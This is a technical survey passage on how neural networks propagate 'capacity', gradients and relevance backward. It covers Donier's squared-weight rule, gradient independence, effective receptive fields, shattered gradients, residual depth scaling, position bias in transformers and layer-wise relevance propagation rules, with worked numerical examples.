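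| Activation | ν | First block | Second block | Capacity of x₁ | Capacity of x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1 | (−0.2, 1.4) | (−0.2, 1.4) | 0.02 | 0.98 |
| ReLU | ½ | (0.2, 1.1) | (−0.5, 1.0) | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| Pseudo-random | 0 | (0.6, 0.8) | (−0.8, 0.6) | 0.50 | 0.50 |

With ReLU, for example, x₁ gets 0.04 + 0.25 = 0.29 of the total 2.5, and x₂ gets 1.21 + 1.00 = 2.21.

In the linear network, the paths from x₁ through the two hidden units nearly cancel, so x₁ gets almost no capacity. Pseudo-random gates separate the paths, so they don't cancel. ReLU's coupling number, ν = ½, is halfway between these two cases, but its capacities are much closer to the linear ones. The capacity of x₁ is 0.5 − 0.96ν/(1 + ν²), so a coupling of ½ moves it 80% of the way from the pseudo-random value to the linear one.

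All three activations give capacities of 0.36 and 0.64 if the only constraint involves h₁, and they give both inputs a capacity of 1 if training can set both output weights freely. The coupling number matters here because one parameter ties the two features together.

#### How far to trust the ReLU figures

The ReLU row treats the gates as independent of the inputs they multiply. Donier notes that this is an approximation that becomes good in large layers. With two inputs, we can compute the averages exactly. Both gates are open only when the input lies between the directions (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6). Inputs in that range tend to have a large x₁ and a small x₂. If the inputs are spread evenly in all directions, the coupling is 0.81 for x₁ and 0.19 for x₂, instead of ½ for both, with a small cross term of 0.09. The capacities become about 0.04 and 0.96, even closer to the linear answer.

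A second difficulty remains even with exact averages. The table adds the capacities of g₁x₁ and g₂x₁ and assigns the sum to x₁, but both gates also depend on x₂. If x₁ is 1, g₁x₁ drops from 1 to 0 when x₂ falls below −0.75, so the freedom to choose a coefficient for g₁x₁ is partly freedom to fit a dependence on x₂. This problem doesn't arise in the linear case, where every gate is 1 and adding across blocks returns the ordinary capacities exactly.

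Donier writes that it isn't clear whether one can still add capacities across blocks for general non-linear functions. One of Donier's suggestions is to accept the sum as an approximation, in the hope that the gates depend only weakly on the inputs. Donier considers this weak dependence more plausible for functions such as ReLU, whose gates take just two values. The ReLU capacities are meaningful only if this assumption holds.

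### Information that the rule discards

The squared-weight rule ignores signs. If we change the output direction from (1, −1) to (1, 1), the linear capacities swap to (0.98, 0.02), because the paths from x₁ now reinforce each other and those from x₂ nearly cancel. The pseudo-random capacities stay at (0.5, 0.5), because the rule uses only the squared weights and each feature's own capacity, and neither changes.

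It also ignores the particular input, including whether a feature is active. D is the same at (2, 1), where both hidden units are on, as at (−2, 1), where both are off. A unit that is off therefore still passes capacity to its inputs, and the result can't explain an individual prediction.

Ecologists faced a similar choice about signs when they began to use small neural networks. They commonly ranked inputs with Garson's algorithm, which is the squared-weight rule with absolute values instead of squares. For each hidden unit, it divides each absolute incoming weight by the sum of those weights and multiplies the result by the absolute outgoing weight. It then adds up the products for each input across the hidden units. *Prediction of phenolic compounds and glucose content from dilute inorganic acid pretreatment* applies it to a model of biomass processing with six inputs. The alternative,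 the connection weight approach, multiplies the signed weights along each path and adds the products. The documentation of an R package on CRAN warns that Garson's algorithm may mislead when weights of opposite sign cancel.

In the example network, Garson's algorithm gives each input 50%, the same as the pseudo-random capacities. The connection weight approach gives −0.2 and 1.4, which are the components of the gradient when both gates are open.

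*An accurate comparison of methods for quantifying variable importance* (Olden, Joy and Death, 2004) compared such methods on simulated data where the true importance of every input was known. The average similarity between true and estimated rankings was 0.92 for the connection weight approach and between 0.28 and 0.74 for the others, with Garson's algorithm lowest. This result counts against using unsigned scores to rank inputs by their effect on the output, but it doesn't refute a rule for dividing capacity, because the test was about influence.

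### When training also changes the lower layers

For simplicity, Donier holds the hidden weights fixed in the derivation, and points out that networks with fixed random weights can perform well. But most networks train all their layers, and changing a hidden weight changes some gates, so C is no longer constant.

Donier suggests a way around this for ReLU, leaky ReLU and the absolute value, whose gates stay constant except where the weighted sum crosses zero. For any finite set of inputs, a small enough change in the weights leaves every gate as it was, so one can differentiate as if the gates were constant. The more inputs there are, the smaller the change must be. Donier therefore warns that the result may hold only if one takes the average over inputs and the derivative together, not one after the other.

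This argument doesn't work for pseudo-random activations. They jump at practically every point, so a small change in a hidden weight has an unpredictable effect on the output and there is no gradient to train with. The assumption that makes the squared-weight rule simple thus also prevents gradient descent from training the layers below. Donier observes that the rule uses only the feature capacities, however one obtains them, and might therefore hold in more cases than the derivation covers, but leaves that question open.

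Lakshminarayanan and Singh measured how much a network loses when its gates can't learn. They used two networks of the same shape, one to set the gates and one to supply the weights that carry the signal. If the first network is fixed, C stays constant even while every layer of the second learns. They tested this with a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. With fixed random gates, it classified 67% of the test images correctly, compared with 80% for an ordinary ReLU network. With fixed gates copied from a trained network and all other weights learned from scratch, it reached almost 80%. Much of what training achieves therefore comes from choosing the gates, and an analysis that holds them constant counts only the freedom that remains after that choice.

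#### Sigmoid and tanh

Donier applied the formulas to the lower layers of a few hand-picked architectures and found that they gave the correct total capacity for ReLU-type functions. In a ReLU network, a hidden unit's incoming and outgoing weights can be rescaled without changing the function, so one parameter per unit is redundant. Deng, Shen and Xiong (2026) prove in *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* that rescaling and reordering units are the only well-behaved transformations of all the weights that never change the function. The example network has six weights and two hidden units, which leaves at most four effective parameters. Grigsby, Lindsey and colleagues (2022) show in *Functional dimension of feedforward ReLU neural networks* that the effective number varies with the values of the weights, so the total capacity depends on where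 training ends.

With tanh, doubling a weighted sum doesn't double the output, so this redundancy disappears and all six weights matter. The formulas would still give only four effective parameters, because they hold the gate constant as the weights change and so use tanh's gate in place of its derivative. Donier concludes that ReLU-type functions may be the only ones for which the analysis works when lower layers learn.

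The sigmoid, an S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 1, fails even when the lower layers are fixed. Its value at zero is ½, so its gate f(z)/z grows without limit as the weighted sum approaches zero. With Gaussian inputs, the average squared gate is infinite, so the matrix C doesn't exist.

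## Do the independence assumptions and their predictions hold in real networks?

The squared-weight rule relies on pseudo-random gates, which no practical network has. Researchers who study gradients derive the same rule in a different way. Let pᵢⱼ be the weight from input i to unit j, and δⱼ the gradient of the output with respect to unit j's weighted sum. The gradient with respect to input i is the sum of pᵢⱼδⱼ over all units j. Squaring it gives the terms pᵢⱼ²δⱼ², plus cross terms that each contain the product of two different weights. If the weights are random with mean zero and independent of the δs, the cross terms average to zero. The average squared gradient then passes backward through squared weights, as capacity does.

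The independence can't hold exactly because the backward signals pass through gates in the layers above, which the forward pass set using the same weights. The rule describes real networks well only if this overlap has little effect.

### Using the same weights in both directions

The backward pass uses the transpose Wᵀ of each forward weight matrix W, but the gradient independence assumption treats Wᵀ as a random matrix independent of W. *Exact Convergence Rates of the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2019) says this approximation is used throughout mean-field theory, which describes wide random networks through the statistics of a typical unit. It also reports that formulas based on the assumption closely match simulations of fully connected, residual and convolutional networks.

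The assumption turns the backward pass into a simple recursion. For two inputs, let D be the average product of their backward signals in a layer. Each step back multiplies D by the average product of the activation function's derivatives at the two inputs. That average depends only on forward-pass statistics, so one can compute those first and then D.

*Tensor Programs II* (Yang, 2020) proves that, for infinitely wide random networks, this shortcut gives the correct neural tangent kernel, which measures how similarly the parameters affect the outputs for two inputs. The proof requires the output weights to be random with mean zero, independent of all other parameters, and not used anywhere else in the network. The result covers convolutional and recurrent networks, transformers and batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's values across a batch of examples. Simulated networks with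 widths from 64 to 8,192 agreed with the limits. *Scaling Limits of Wide Neural Networks with Weight Sharing* (2019) had already justified the assumption for standard architectures without batch normalisation, and *Tensor Programs III* (2020) gives a second proof.

Yang also gives a counterexample in which the prediction fails without the condition. The network has two hidden layers of n units and the activation function f(z) = z². The first layer's values all equal 1, the weights W into the second layer have mean zero and variance 1/n, and the output is the average of the second layer's values. Apart from a constant factor, the backward signal at the first layer is 2WᵀW times a vector of ones. If Wᵀ were independent of W, its entries would have mean 0 and variance 4. But each entry includes twice the sum of the squared weights in one column of W, and that sum is close to 1. The true mean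 is therefore 2, and the average squared signal is 8 instead of 4. Random output weights with mean zero remove the error because they multiply each squared weight by a number that is equally likely to be positive or negative.

Training breaks the assumption at the first step. For one example, the gradient of the loss with respect to W is δxᵀ, where x holds the activations entering the layer and δ now includes the derivative of the loss. A step of size η changes W to W − ηδxᵀ. If the same δ arrives again, the layer passes back Wᵀδ − η|δ|²x, which contains a multiple of the forward activations. Training also adapts the output weights to the rest of the network, which violates Yang's condition.

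How much this matters depends on how far the weights move during training. Yang describes an infinite-width limit in which the tangent kernel stays constant, so calculations made at initialisation remain correct. In that limit, however, the network behaves like a model that is linear in its parameters. Practical networks perform much better outside it, as Lakshminarayanan and Singh's comparison of random and learned gates showed.

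### From many layers to diffusion

The squared-weight rule therefore has some support for random weights. To see what it predicts for deep networks, suppose a network has L layers and each propagation matrix has the form I + Δ/L, where I is the identity matrix. Each layer passes most of a position's capacity straight back and moves a share of order 1/L elsewhere. Donier uses this form to approximate residual networks, whose layers add a correction to their input instead of replacing it.

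Let t be the fraction of layers crossed on the way back from the output, and π(t) the capacities at that depth. Crossing one layer raises t by 1/L and adds (Δ/L)π to the capacities. For large L, this becomes the differential equation

π′(t) = Δπ(t).

In a convolutional network with small filters, Δ moves capacity only between neighbouring positions. Suppose each position passes a share a/L to its left neighbour and b/L to its right neighbour. Capacity then spreads like a crowd of random walkers, and if it varies smoothly across positions, the equation becomes

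∂π/∂t = −v ∂π/∂x + 𝒟 ∂²π/∂x², with v = b − a and 𝒟 = (a + b)/2.

The first term shifts the capacity and the second spreads it out. Capacity that starts at one point becomes a Gaussian, or bell curve, centred a distance vt away with variance 2𝒟t. If the weights vary randomly from layer to layer, neither side is favoured, so v is zero. The Gaussian's width is the square root of its variance, so it grows as the square root of the number of layers crossed.

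For example, if each of 100 layers passes 18% of a position's capacity to each neighbour, the variance rises by 0.36 per layer, so the width is 3 positions after 25 layers and 6 after 100. With 400 layers and the same shares, the width reaches 12, but if the shares fall to 4.5%, as the form I + Δ/L requires, it reaches only 6. The square-root law therefore describes growth within one network, or between networks with identical layers, but not between networks whose shares shrink as layers are added.

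The shift matters when layers use only current and earlier inputs. Suppose 24 attention layers each take a plain average of the latest 100 tokens, with no residual connections. Influence moves back 49.5 tokens per layer on average, or 1,188 in total, with a standard deviation of 141. The stack can reach back 2,376 tokens, but nearly all its influence falls in a band less than 600 tokens wide around the middle of that range.

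### Effective receptive fields

A unit's theoretical receptive field is the part of the input connected to it. In *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2017) asked how much of that region has a non-negligible influence on the unit. They set the gradient at the centre of the output to 1 and everywhere else to 0, then propagated it back to the image.

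Luo and colleagues start with a stack of n one-dimensional convolutions whose k weights all equal one. With k = 2, the number of paths from the output to each input is a binomial coefficient, and these coefficients approach a Gaussian as n grows. For random weights, they apply the same calculation to the variance of the gradient. The standard deviation of the Gaussian is √(n(k² − 1)/12), so it grows in proportion to √n, whereas the theoretical receptive field grows in proportion to n. With filters three pixels wide, 20 layers give a theoretical field of 41 pixels and a standard deviation of 3.7 pixels, while 80 layers give 161 and 7.3.

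Measurements on artificial networks came close to these predictions. The size of the effective receptive field grew as the number of layers to the power 0.56, where the theory gives 0.5. Its ratio to the theoretical receptive field fell with an exponent of −0.43 instead of −0.5. Networks without non-linear functions produced clean Gaussians, and ReLU networks produced approximate ones. Averaging over 100 runs with different weights and inputs made the approximate ones more regular.

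Donier cites this work as support for the capacity analysis, since both predict a Gaussian that widens as the square root of depth. But the agreement is weak evidence about capacity itself. Both calculations pass non-negative numbers backward through squared local weights, and by the central limit theorem almost any process that adds up many small, independent steps gives the same result. Luo and colleagues derive it for linear networks, which have no gates, so their derivation can't test whether pseudo-random gates are a good approximation. They also concede that independence between gradients and weights generally fails once a network has non-linear functions. *How deep convolutional neural networks lose spatial information with training* (2022) obtains the same square-root growth by following a single bright pixel forward through uniform filters. None of these studies measured capacity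 in a non-linear network.

Dilated convolutions test the Gaussian prediction more sharply, because the central limit theorem needs steps of similar size, and a few large steps dominate when gaps double from layer to layer. In the six-layer WaveNet-style model, exactly one path leads to each of the 64 inputs. With equal weights, each input receives 1/64 of the capacity, so the pattern is flat rather than Gaussian. Donier's third paper, *Scaling up deep neural networks*, nevertheless predicts a Gaussian for exponentially growing gaps, with a width of roughly the largest receptive field divided by √L. Luo and colleagues saw a rectangular pattern when they replaced three of 15 layers with dilated ones.

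Training also enlarged the effective receptive field in two residual networks. The first, which labelled street scenes, had a theoretical field 505 pixels across. Its effective field was about 100 pixels in diameter before training and almost 150 afterward. The second network classified small photographs, and its effective field grew much larger but still didn't fill the 32-pixel image. Effective fields therefore remained much smaller than theoretical ones in both networks after training, but a calculation with random weights underestimated the first network's trained field by about a third.

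Luo and colleagues tried to correct this by making the initial weights smaller at the centre of each filter and larger at the edges. Training was 30% faster in a few cases, but the benefit was not consistent.

### Shattered gradients

The size of a gradient at one input doesn't determine how gradients at different inputs are related. In *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) studied this relationship by plotting the gradients of untrained ReLU networks, which turned one number into another, at 256 evenly spaced inputs between −2 and 2. Neighbouring inputs had similar gradients in a network with one hidden layer, but with 24 layers the gradients looked like white noise. Averaging such gradients over many examples gives an optimiser little useful direction.

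They explain this by counting open gates. They assume that a typical input opens half the gates in a layer and that a quarter are open for both of two typical inputs. Random weights make different paths uncorrelated, so the covariance between two gradients comes only from paths that are open for both inputs. With weights scaled to keep the variance constant, each layer halves the covariance, so the correlation after L layers is 1/2ᴸ. The factor of ½ matches ReLU's coupling number, but here it comes from comparing one unit on two inputs instead of two units on one input.

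In simulations, the assumption about shared gates held on average only with batch normalisation. Without it, two inputs opened more and more of the same gates as depth increased, and many units in the fiftieth layer were always on or always off.

Skip connections, which carry a layer's input past it unchanged, preserve little correlation in deep networks. They add 1 to the factors by which each layer multiplies the variance and the covariance, so the variance doubles and the covariance grows by a factor of 1.5. The correlation after L layers is then (3/4)ᴸ, which is less than one in a million for 50 layers. Adding batch normalisation preserves more correlation because it shrinks the contribution of later layers relative to the growing sum. The correlation then falls roughly as 1/(β√L), where β multiplies each layer's correction. For 100 layers, the predicted correlation is 0.7 with β = 0.1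 and 0.1 with β = 1.

Balduzzi and colleagues also consider a network of L layers in which each layer multiplies its input by √(1 − 1/L) and its correction by 1/√L. The correlation per layer is then 1 − 1/(2L), and the correlation across all L layers approaches 1/√e, about 0.61, as the network gets deeper. With pseudo-random gates, the corrections for two inputs would be uncorrelated, and the total would approach 1/e, about 0.37.

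To test whether shattering harms training, Balduzzi and colleagues initialised a network to be exactly linear by pairing each ReLU with a mirrored one, so that the pair's combined output was Wx. With 198 layers, this network classified small photographs about as well as a residual network, while an ordinary ReLU network did worse than a linear model, which got 40% right. The initialisation also used orthogonal weight matrices, so shattering may not explain the entire difference. The theory covers only untrained networks, and Balduzzi and colleagues expect shattering to decrease during training.

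Donier offers a parallel account in terms of capacity. In an L-layer residual network with propagation matrices I + Δ/L, the heaviest path from an output position back to the input keeps a weight of order 1 however many layers there are. With uniform filters of width r and no residual connections, every path has weight r⁻ᴸ, which quickly becomes negligible as L grows. But the number of paths can compensate for their small weights. With r = 3 and 50 layers, each path carries about 10⁻²⁴ of the capacity, yet the capacity forms a smooth Gaussian with a width of 5.8 positions. The squared-weight matrices are also the same for every input, so they can't represent a correlation between gradients at two inputs, and the link to shattering is only an analogy.

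### Should residual weights shrink as 1/√L?

*Scaling up deep neural networks* conjectures from this analogy that a deep network can avoid shattering only if capacity propagation has a non-degenerate limit as the number of layers, L, grows. Capacity propagates according to the squared weights, so residual weights of size 1/√L move a share of the capacity of order 1/L per layer, as diffusion requires. According to Donier, larger weights would lead to shattering, and smaller ones would leave capacity where it started.

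The same reasoning implies that weights should shrink as 1/√(CL) in a network with C channels, which agrees with a standard initialisation rule that divides by √C. Biases should shrink as 1/√L because they take a share of the capacity at every layer. If that share stayed at 10%, only 0.5% of the capacity would reach the input after 50 layers. Donier ran no experiments and asked for empirical tests.

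Later researchers studied the same question under the name "depth scaling". They write a residual layer as h + L⁻ᵅF(h) and ask which exponent α works best. *MuCon* (2026) gives the argument for a minimum of ½. If the corrections from the L layers are roughly independent and similar in size, their total variance is proportional to L¹⁻²ᵅ, which grows without limit when α is below ½. Depth-μP, an extension of Yang's Tensor Programs work, is based on α = ½. *Learning Rate Transfer and Feature Learning Across Depth for Constrained Spectral Optimizers* (2026) explains that this choice keeps the combined contribution of the residual layers from vanishing in an infinitely deep network. So far, the theory agrees with Donier.

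CompleteP, the scheme introduced in *Don't be lazy* (2025), uses α = 1 instead, because changes made by training add up differently from random weights. Random corrections partly cancel, so their sum grows only as √L. Training pushes many layers in directions that reinforce each other, so these changes can add up in proportion to L. With α = ½, aligned changes would total √L times the relative change in each layer, so each layer can change by only about 1/√L if the total is to stay finite. With α = 1, every layer can change substantially.

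The table shows the consequences for weights of each size. Its last column applies Balduzzi and colleagues' assumptions to an untrained network.

| Residual weights | Sum of squares over L layers | Sum if aligned | Gradient correlation as L grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | L | L | 0 |
| 1/√L | 1 | √L | 0.61 |
| 1/L | 1/L | 1 | 1 |

With weights of 1/L, the sum of squares goes to zero as L grows, so the squared-weight rule predicts that capacity doesn't spread at all. Donier counts this limit as degenerate. But gradients at different inputs become perfectly correlated in this limit, which is the opposite of shattering, so the conjecture, read literally, is false for untrained networks. It also doesn't account for training, since trained weights of size 1/L can still have a combined effect of order 1 if they align.

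Experiments mostly favour α = 1. The usual test is whether the best learning rate for a shallow network is also the best for a deeper one, since developers could then avoid tuning the large model. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025) notes that every α from ½ to 1 has a well-defined limit if the learning rate is adjusted, but credits CompleteP (α = 1) with the best transfer for transformers trained with Adam, a standard optimiser. In its own experiments with other optimisers, α = 1 gave consistently lower loss than leaving the residual layers unscaled.

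*Spectral Condition for μP under Width-Depth Scaling* (2026) ties the choice to the number of weight matrices in each residual branch. It recommends Depth-μP for branches with one matrix and CompleteP for branches with two or more, such as a transformer's. In tests on GPT-2-style transformers, the best learning rate stayed stable under CompleteP but shifted under Depth-μP as depth increased. The number of matrices may also explain why Donier's analysis pointed to ½, since it considered branches with only one. *GQA-μP* (2026) derives CompleteP's scaling without assuming that each layer must learn substantially, and finds that branches vanish when α exceeds 1.

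Not every experiment shows a clear advantage. *Optimal Scaling Needs Optimal Norm* (2025) compared three ways to scale residual branches and found that the best learning rate stayed near 2⁻² under all of them, at least with the optimiser it used. None of these experiments measured capacity or shattering, so they test Donier's practical advice more directly than the theory behind it. The recommended residual weights were the largest that were safe at initialisation but, for most transformers, not the best for training.

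### Which positions matter in an untrained transformer?

Language models often use information at the beginning and end of a long prompt better than information in the middle, a pattern called "lost in the middle". *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (Chowdhury, 2026) uses backward propagation to argue that part of the cause is present before training.

In an untrained transformer, attention is nearly uniform, so each token takes an average of itself and all earlier tokens. Chowdhury writes this as a matrix M, in which row i has i entries equal to 1/i. A layer with a residual connection becomes N = (1 − α)I + αM, where α is now the weight of attention. N has the same form as the propagation matrices above, with α in place of 1/L. The last row of Nᴴ gives the influence of each position on the final token after H layers.

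With three tokens, two layers and no residual connections, the last row of M² is (0.61, 0.28, 0.11). The first token dominates because it contributes to every average in the first layer, and the second layer averages those averages. With α = ½, the last row of N² is (0.32, 0.24, 0.44). The residual path preserves more of the last token's influence, so the middle token now has the least.

Let x be a token's position as a fraction of the prompt length. For long prompts, the token's influence in a network without residual connections is proportional to (ln 1/x)ᴴ⁻¹/(H − 1)!. Chowdhury calls the middle of the prompt a "factorial dead zone", but the factorial alone greatly exaggerates the effect in a network with residual connections, because many paths skip most of the attention layers. Halfway through the prompt, a 24-layer model has an influence density of about 10⁻²⁶ without residual connections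 and about 10⁻⁴ with them at α = ½.

Chowdhury tested the theory on Qwen2-0.5B, a 24-layer language model, with random weights and an input of 2,048 tokens, and measured influence as the size of the gradient of the sum of all output scores. The resulting ranking of positions had a correlation of 0.99 with the theoretical ranking. Removing the model's positional encoding, which marks each token's position, made almost no difference. Influence had the same U shape in untrained GPT-2 models.

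The U shape also remained after training. In the fully trained Qwen2 model, averaged over 200 sequences, the highest influence was about 1,000 times the lowest, compared with about 100 times before training. But training added details that the theory doesn't predict. The peak at the end spread over the last 10–15% of the tokens, and sharp spikes appeared at the boundaries between documents. In a separate run, the spikes emerged within about 50 training steps, while the middle stayed low.

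*A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues, 2026) applies similar matrices to trained models with 3 to 176 billion parameters. It estimates the weight of attention separately for each layer from the forward pass, by comparing the size of the attention output with that of the residual stream. For models with one type of positional encoding, it also removes all dependence on content from the attention matrices. The paper then compares the profile of predicted influence with that of average gradients. It measures the difference as the distance influence would have to move to turn one profile into the other, as a fraction of the prompt length.

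| Weight of attention in each layer | Mean distance from measured influence |
|---|---|
| 1 (no residual path) | 0.62 |
| ½ | 0.60 |
| Estimated for each layer | 0.09 |

These averages cover 30 combinations of models and datasets. Giving attention half the weight is nearly as bad as ignoring the residual path, because in a deep network both choices concentrate the influence on the first token. Herasimchyk and colleagues prove that, in the limit of infinite depth, later tokens keep some influence if the total weight of attention over all layers is finite, but the first token has all the influence if that total is infinite.

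Chowdhury objects that estimates from trained models can't separate the effects of architecture from those of learning. The objection is fair regarding the pattern's origin, but it doesn't affect the accuracy of the predictions, since the estimates use no gradients or other measurements of influence. Herasimchyk and colleagues also tested the theory by rescaling the attention branches of six models. In all 24 comparisons, it correctly predicted whether the influence of early or recent tokens would rise or fall.

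*An Adjoint-Sensitivity Framework for Lost-in-the-Middle Phenomena in Causal Residual Transformers* (2026) gives training a larger role. In its mathematical model, training determines which positions gain or lose influence, while the residual path separately preserves the influence of recent tokens. It proposes changing the training objective or the architecture to make influence more even across positions. This may or may not improve a model's answers, because the model may still retrieve information from the middle of a prompt when the gradient there is low. Chowdhury does not claim that gradient size measures retrieval accuracy, and Herasimchyk and colleagues leave the connection to future work.

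## How do relevance rules divide an output among the inputs?

Capacities and average gradients describe a network's behaviour over many inputs. Relevance propagation instead takes the output for one input and divides it among the input dimensions. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) introduced it as a set of constraints that many formulas can satisfy.

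The output unit starts with relevance equal to the output value. Each unit j then divides its relevance Rⱼ among the units that feed into it, and each of those units' relevance is the sum of the shares it receives. The shares from j must add up to Rⱼ, so the total relevance stays the same from layer to layer, and the relevances of the inputs add up to the output. This property is called conservation.

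In matrix terms, each layer has a propagation matrix Z, whose entry Zᵢⱼ is the fraction of Rⱼ that goes to input i:

relevance(layer below) = Z × relevance(layer above).

Conservation holds if every column of Z sums to 1. The rules differ in how they fill in Z.

### Filling in the matrix

Let xᵢ be a value entering the layer, either a network input or the output of a hidden unit below. Its contribution to unit j's weighted sum zⱼ is cᵢⱼ = xᵢpᵢⱼ, where pᵢⱼ is the weight. We write [c]⁺ for the positive part of c, which is 0 if c is negative, and [c]⁻ for the size of its negative part. Sums run over all inputs k of unit j. The table applies each rule to both layers of the example network at x = (2, 1), where the output is 1.

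| Rule | Fraction of Rⱼ sent to input i | Scores of x₁, x₂ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | cᵢⱼ / zⱼ | −0.4, 1.4 | 1 |
| Epsilon (ε = 0.1) | cᵢⱼ / (zⱼ + ε × sign of zⱼ) | −0.28, 1.19 | 0.91 |
| Gamma (γ = 1) | (cᵢⱼ + γxᵢ[pᵢⱼ]⁺) / Σₖ(cₖⱼ + γxₖ[pₖⱼ]⁺) | 0.39, 0.61 | 1 |
| Alpha-beta (α = 2, β = 1) | α[cᵢⱼ]⁺ / Σₖ[cₖⱼ]⁺ − β[cᵢⱼ]⁻ / Σₖ[cₖⱼ]⁻ | 0.4, 2.6 | 3 |
| Positive-only (z⁺) | [cᵢⱼ]⁺ / Σₖ[cₖⱼ]⁺ | 0.6, 0.4 | 1 |
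| Squared-weight (w²) | pᵢⱼ² / Σₖpₖⱼ² | 0.5, 0.5 | 1 |

The basic rule divides relevance in proportion to contributions. The hidden values h₁ = 2 and h₂ = 1 contribute 2 and −1 to the output, so their relevances are 2 and −1. The two inputs contribute 1.2 and 0.8 to h₁ and receive the same amounts of relevance from it. They contribute 1.6 and −0.6 to h₂, but receive −1.6 and 0.6 from it because its relevance is −1. In total, the first input receives −0.4 and the second receives 1.4.

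This rule is unstable when large contributions nearly cancel. If a unit receives 5 and −4.99, its weighted sum is 0.01 and the two fractions are 500 and −499. The epsilon rule keeps the denominator away from zero, but some relevance disappears at every unit, and a very large ε absorbs all of it. Even ε = 1 would absorb 58% of the output in the example.

Bach and colleagues proposed the alpha-beta rule to stabilise the scores without this loss. It normalises positive and negative contributions separately and weights them by the factors α and β. (They write the rule with a plus sign and require α + β = 1, while later papers use the minus sign in the table and require α − β = 1.) The rule conserves relevance only at units that receive contributions of both signs. In the example, h₁ receives no negative contribution, so nothing offsets the doubling of its positive shares. It passes back 4 instead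 of 2, and the total rises to 3.

The positive-only rule is the special case α = 1, β = 0. It ignores negative contributions, so if the output is positive, no score can be negative. In the example, all the relevance goes through h₁, which divides it in the ratio 1.2 to 0.8. The gamma rule equals the basic rule at γ = 0 and approaches the positive-only rule as γ grows. The squared-weight rule ignores the input values and was intended for layers whose inputs can be any real number.

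Practitioners often mix rules within one network. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* used the epsilon rule with ε = 1 for the final classification layer and an alpha-beta rule for the convolutional layers below it.

DeepLIFT divides a different quantity: the change in output between x and a reference input x⁰, such as an image of zeros or a blurred version of the photograph. Sixt and colleagues describe it as backpropagation with finite differences in place of derivatives. In its Rescale version, each gate becomes

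(f(z) − f(z⁰)) / (z − z⁰),

where z⁰ is the unit's weighted sum at the reference. The last step multiplies by xᵢ − xᵢ⁰ instead of xᵢ. With a reference of zero and no biases, this ratio is the ordinary gate, so DeepLIFT gives the same scores as the basic rule.

The scores depend on the reference. With x⁰ = (0, 1), the second hidden unit's weighted sum rises from −0.6 to 1 and its output from 0 to 1, so the ratio is 1/1.6 = 0.625. The score of x₁ is (0.6 − 0.625 × 0.8) × 2 = 0.2, which equals the effect of setting x₁ to zero. The score of x₂ is 0 because x₂ equals its reference value.

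DeepLIFT can also keep separate scores r⁺ and r⁻ for upward and downward changes. An input above its reference then receives (W⁺)ᵀr⁺ + (W⁻)ᵀr⁻, where W⁺ and W⁻ hold the positive and negative weights. The negative weights multiply r⁻ because raising an input with a negative weight lowers the unit it feeds.

### The basic rule is gradient times input

In a ReLU network without biases, the basic rule gives each input its value times the gradient. To prove this, we write the rule's propagation matrix for the first layer as

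Z₁ = X W₁ᵀ V₁⁻¹,

where X has the inputs on its diagonal and V₁ the weighted sums. The next matrix is Z₂ = H₁W₂ᵀV₂⁻¹, where H₁ has the first hidden layer's values on its diagonal. In the product Z₁Z₂, the two diagonal matrices V₁⁻¹ and H₁ meet. Their product has entries hⱼ/zⱼ, which are the gates, so V₁⁻¹H₁ = G₁. (A unit with z = 0 has no relevance to pass on, so we can set its ratio to 0.)

The same thing happens between every pair of layers. At the top, the rule divides by the output y and multiplies by the starting relevance, which is also y, so the two cancel. For three hidden layers, the scores are

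X W₁ᵀG₁ W₂ᵀG₂ W₃ᵀG₃ a.

Everything after X is the gradient, which completes the proof. In the example, (2, 1) times (−0.2, 1.4), entry by entry, gives (−0.4, 1.4).

ReLU matters only in the final step. With tanh, the basic rule still gives the input times a product of weights and gates, but that product is no longer the gradient. The identity holds with biases as long as zⱼ includes them, but relevance is not conserved, because each unit loses a fraction bⱼ/zⱼ of its relevance to its bias bⱼ.

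### Conservation does not single out an answer

The basic, positive-only and squared-weight rules all conserve the output of 1, but they differ on whether x₁ raised or lowered it. Bach and colleagues warned that conservation alone guarantees neither a unique nor a meaningful division. Their counterexample divides a linear model's prediction among its inputs in proportion to the absolute values of their terms. If the terms are 3 and −2, the scores are 0.6 and 0.4, so the second input appears to support an output that it reduced.

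Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2015), in *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition*, also require scores to be non-negative, and call a method that meets both conditions consistent. They point out that two useless methods also qualify, one that spreads the output evenly over all pixels and one that assigns all of it to the first pixel. In the example network, the squared-weight rule happens to give the same scores as the even spread.

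Bach and colleagues also suggest requiring that, when a unit's relevance and weighted sum are positive, an input with a larger positive contribution receives no less relevance than one with a smaller contribution. This condition does exclude some rules, including the squared-weight rule, which gives x₁ 36% of h₁'s relevance and x₂ 64%, even though x₁ contributes 1.2 to h₁ and x₂ only 0.8.

Conservation can rule out the answer a user wants. If the output is 1, a method that conserves it cannot return the two removal effects, 0.2 and 1.4, because they add up to 1.6.

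### Deep Taylor decomposition

Montavon and colleagues looked for a principle that would produce the rules instead of merely permitting them. They started from a first-order Taylor expansion, which approximates a function near a chosen point by a linear map. If the output is zero at a nearby root point x̃, then

y(x) ≈ gradient at x̃ · (x − x̃),

and each term of this sum can serve as the relevance of one input. For a network that detects buildings, a good root point would be the same photograph with only the building blurred.

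Such a point is hard to find for a whole network. The search may not succeed, and it can end at an image that looks identical to the original, which explains nothing. Deep Taylor decomposition therefore expands each unit's relevance separately. Suppose that unit j's relevance is its output hⱼ times a positive constant qⱼ. We start at x and move in some direction v until zⱼ reaches zero, which leads to the root point

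x̃ = x − (zⱼ / pⱼ·v) v.

The Taylor terms then give input i the fraction pᵢⱼvᵢ / (pⱼ·v) of the unit's relevance. Four of the rules in the table follow from different choices of v. For the second hidden unit, with weights (0.8, −0.6), they are:

| Direction v | Root point | Fractions for x₁, x₂ | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| The weights | (1.2, 1.6) | 0.64, 0.36 | Squared-weight |
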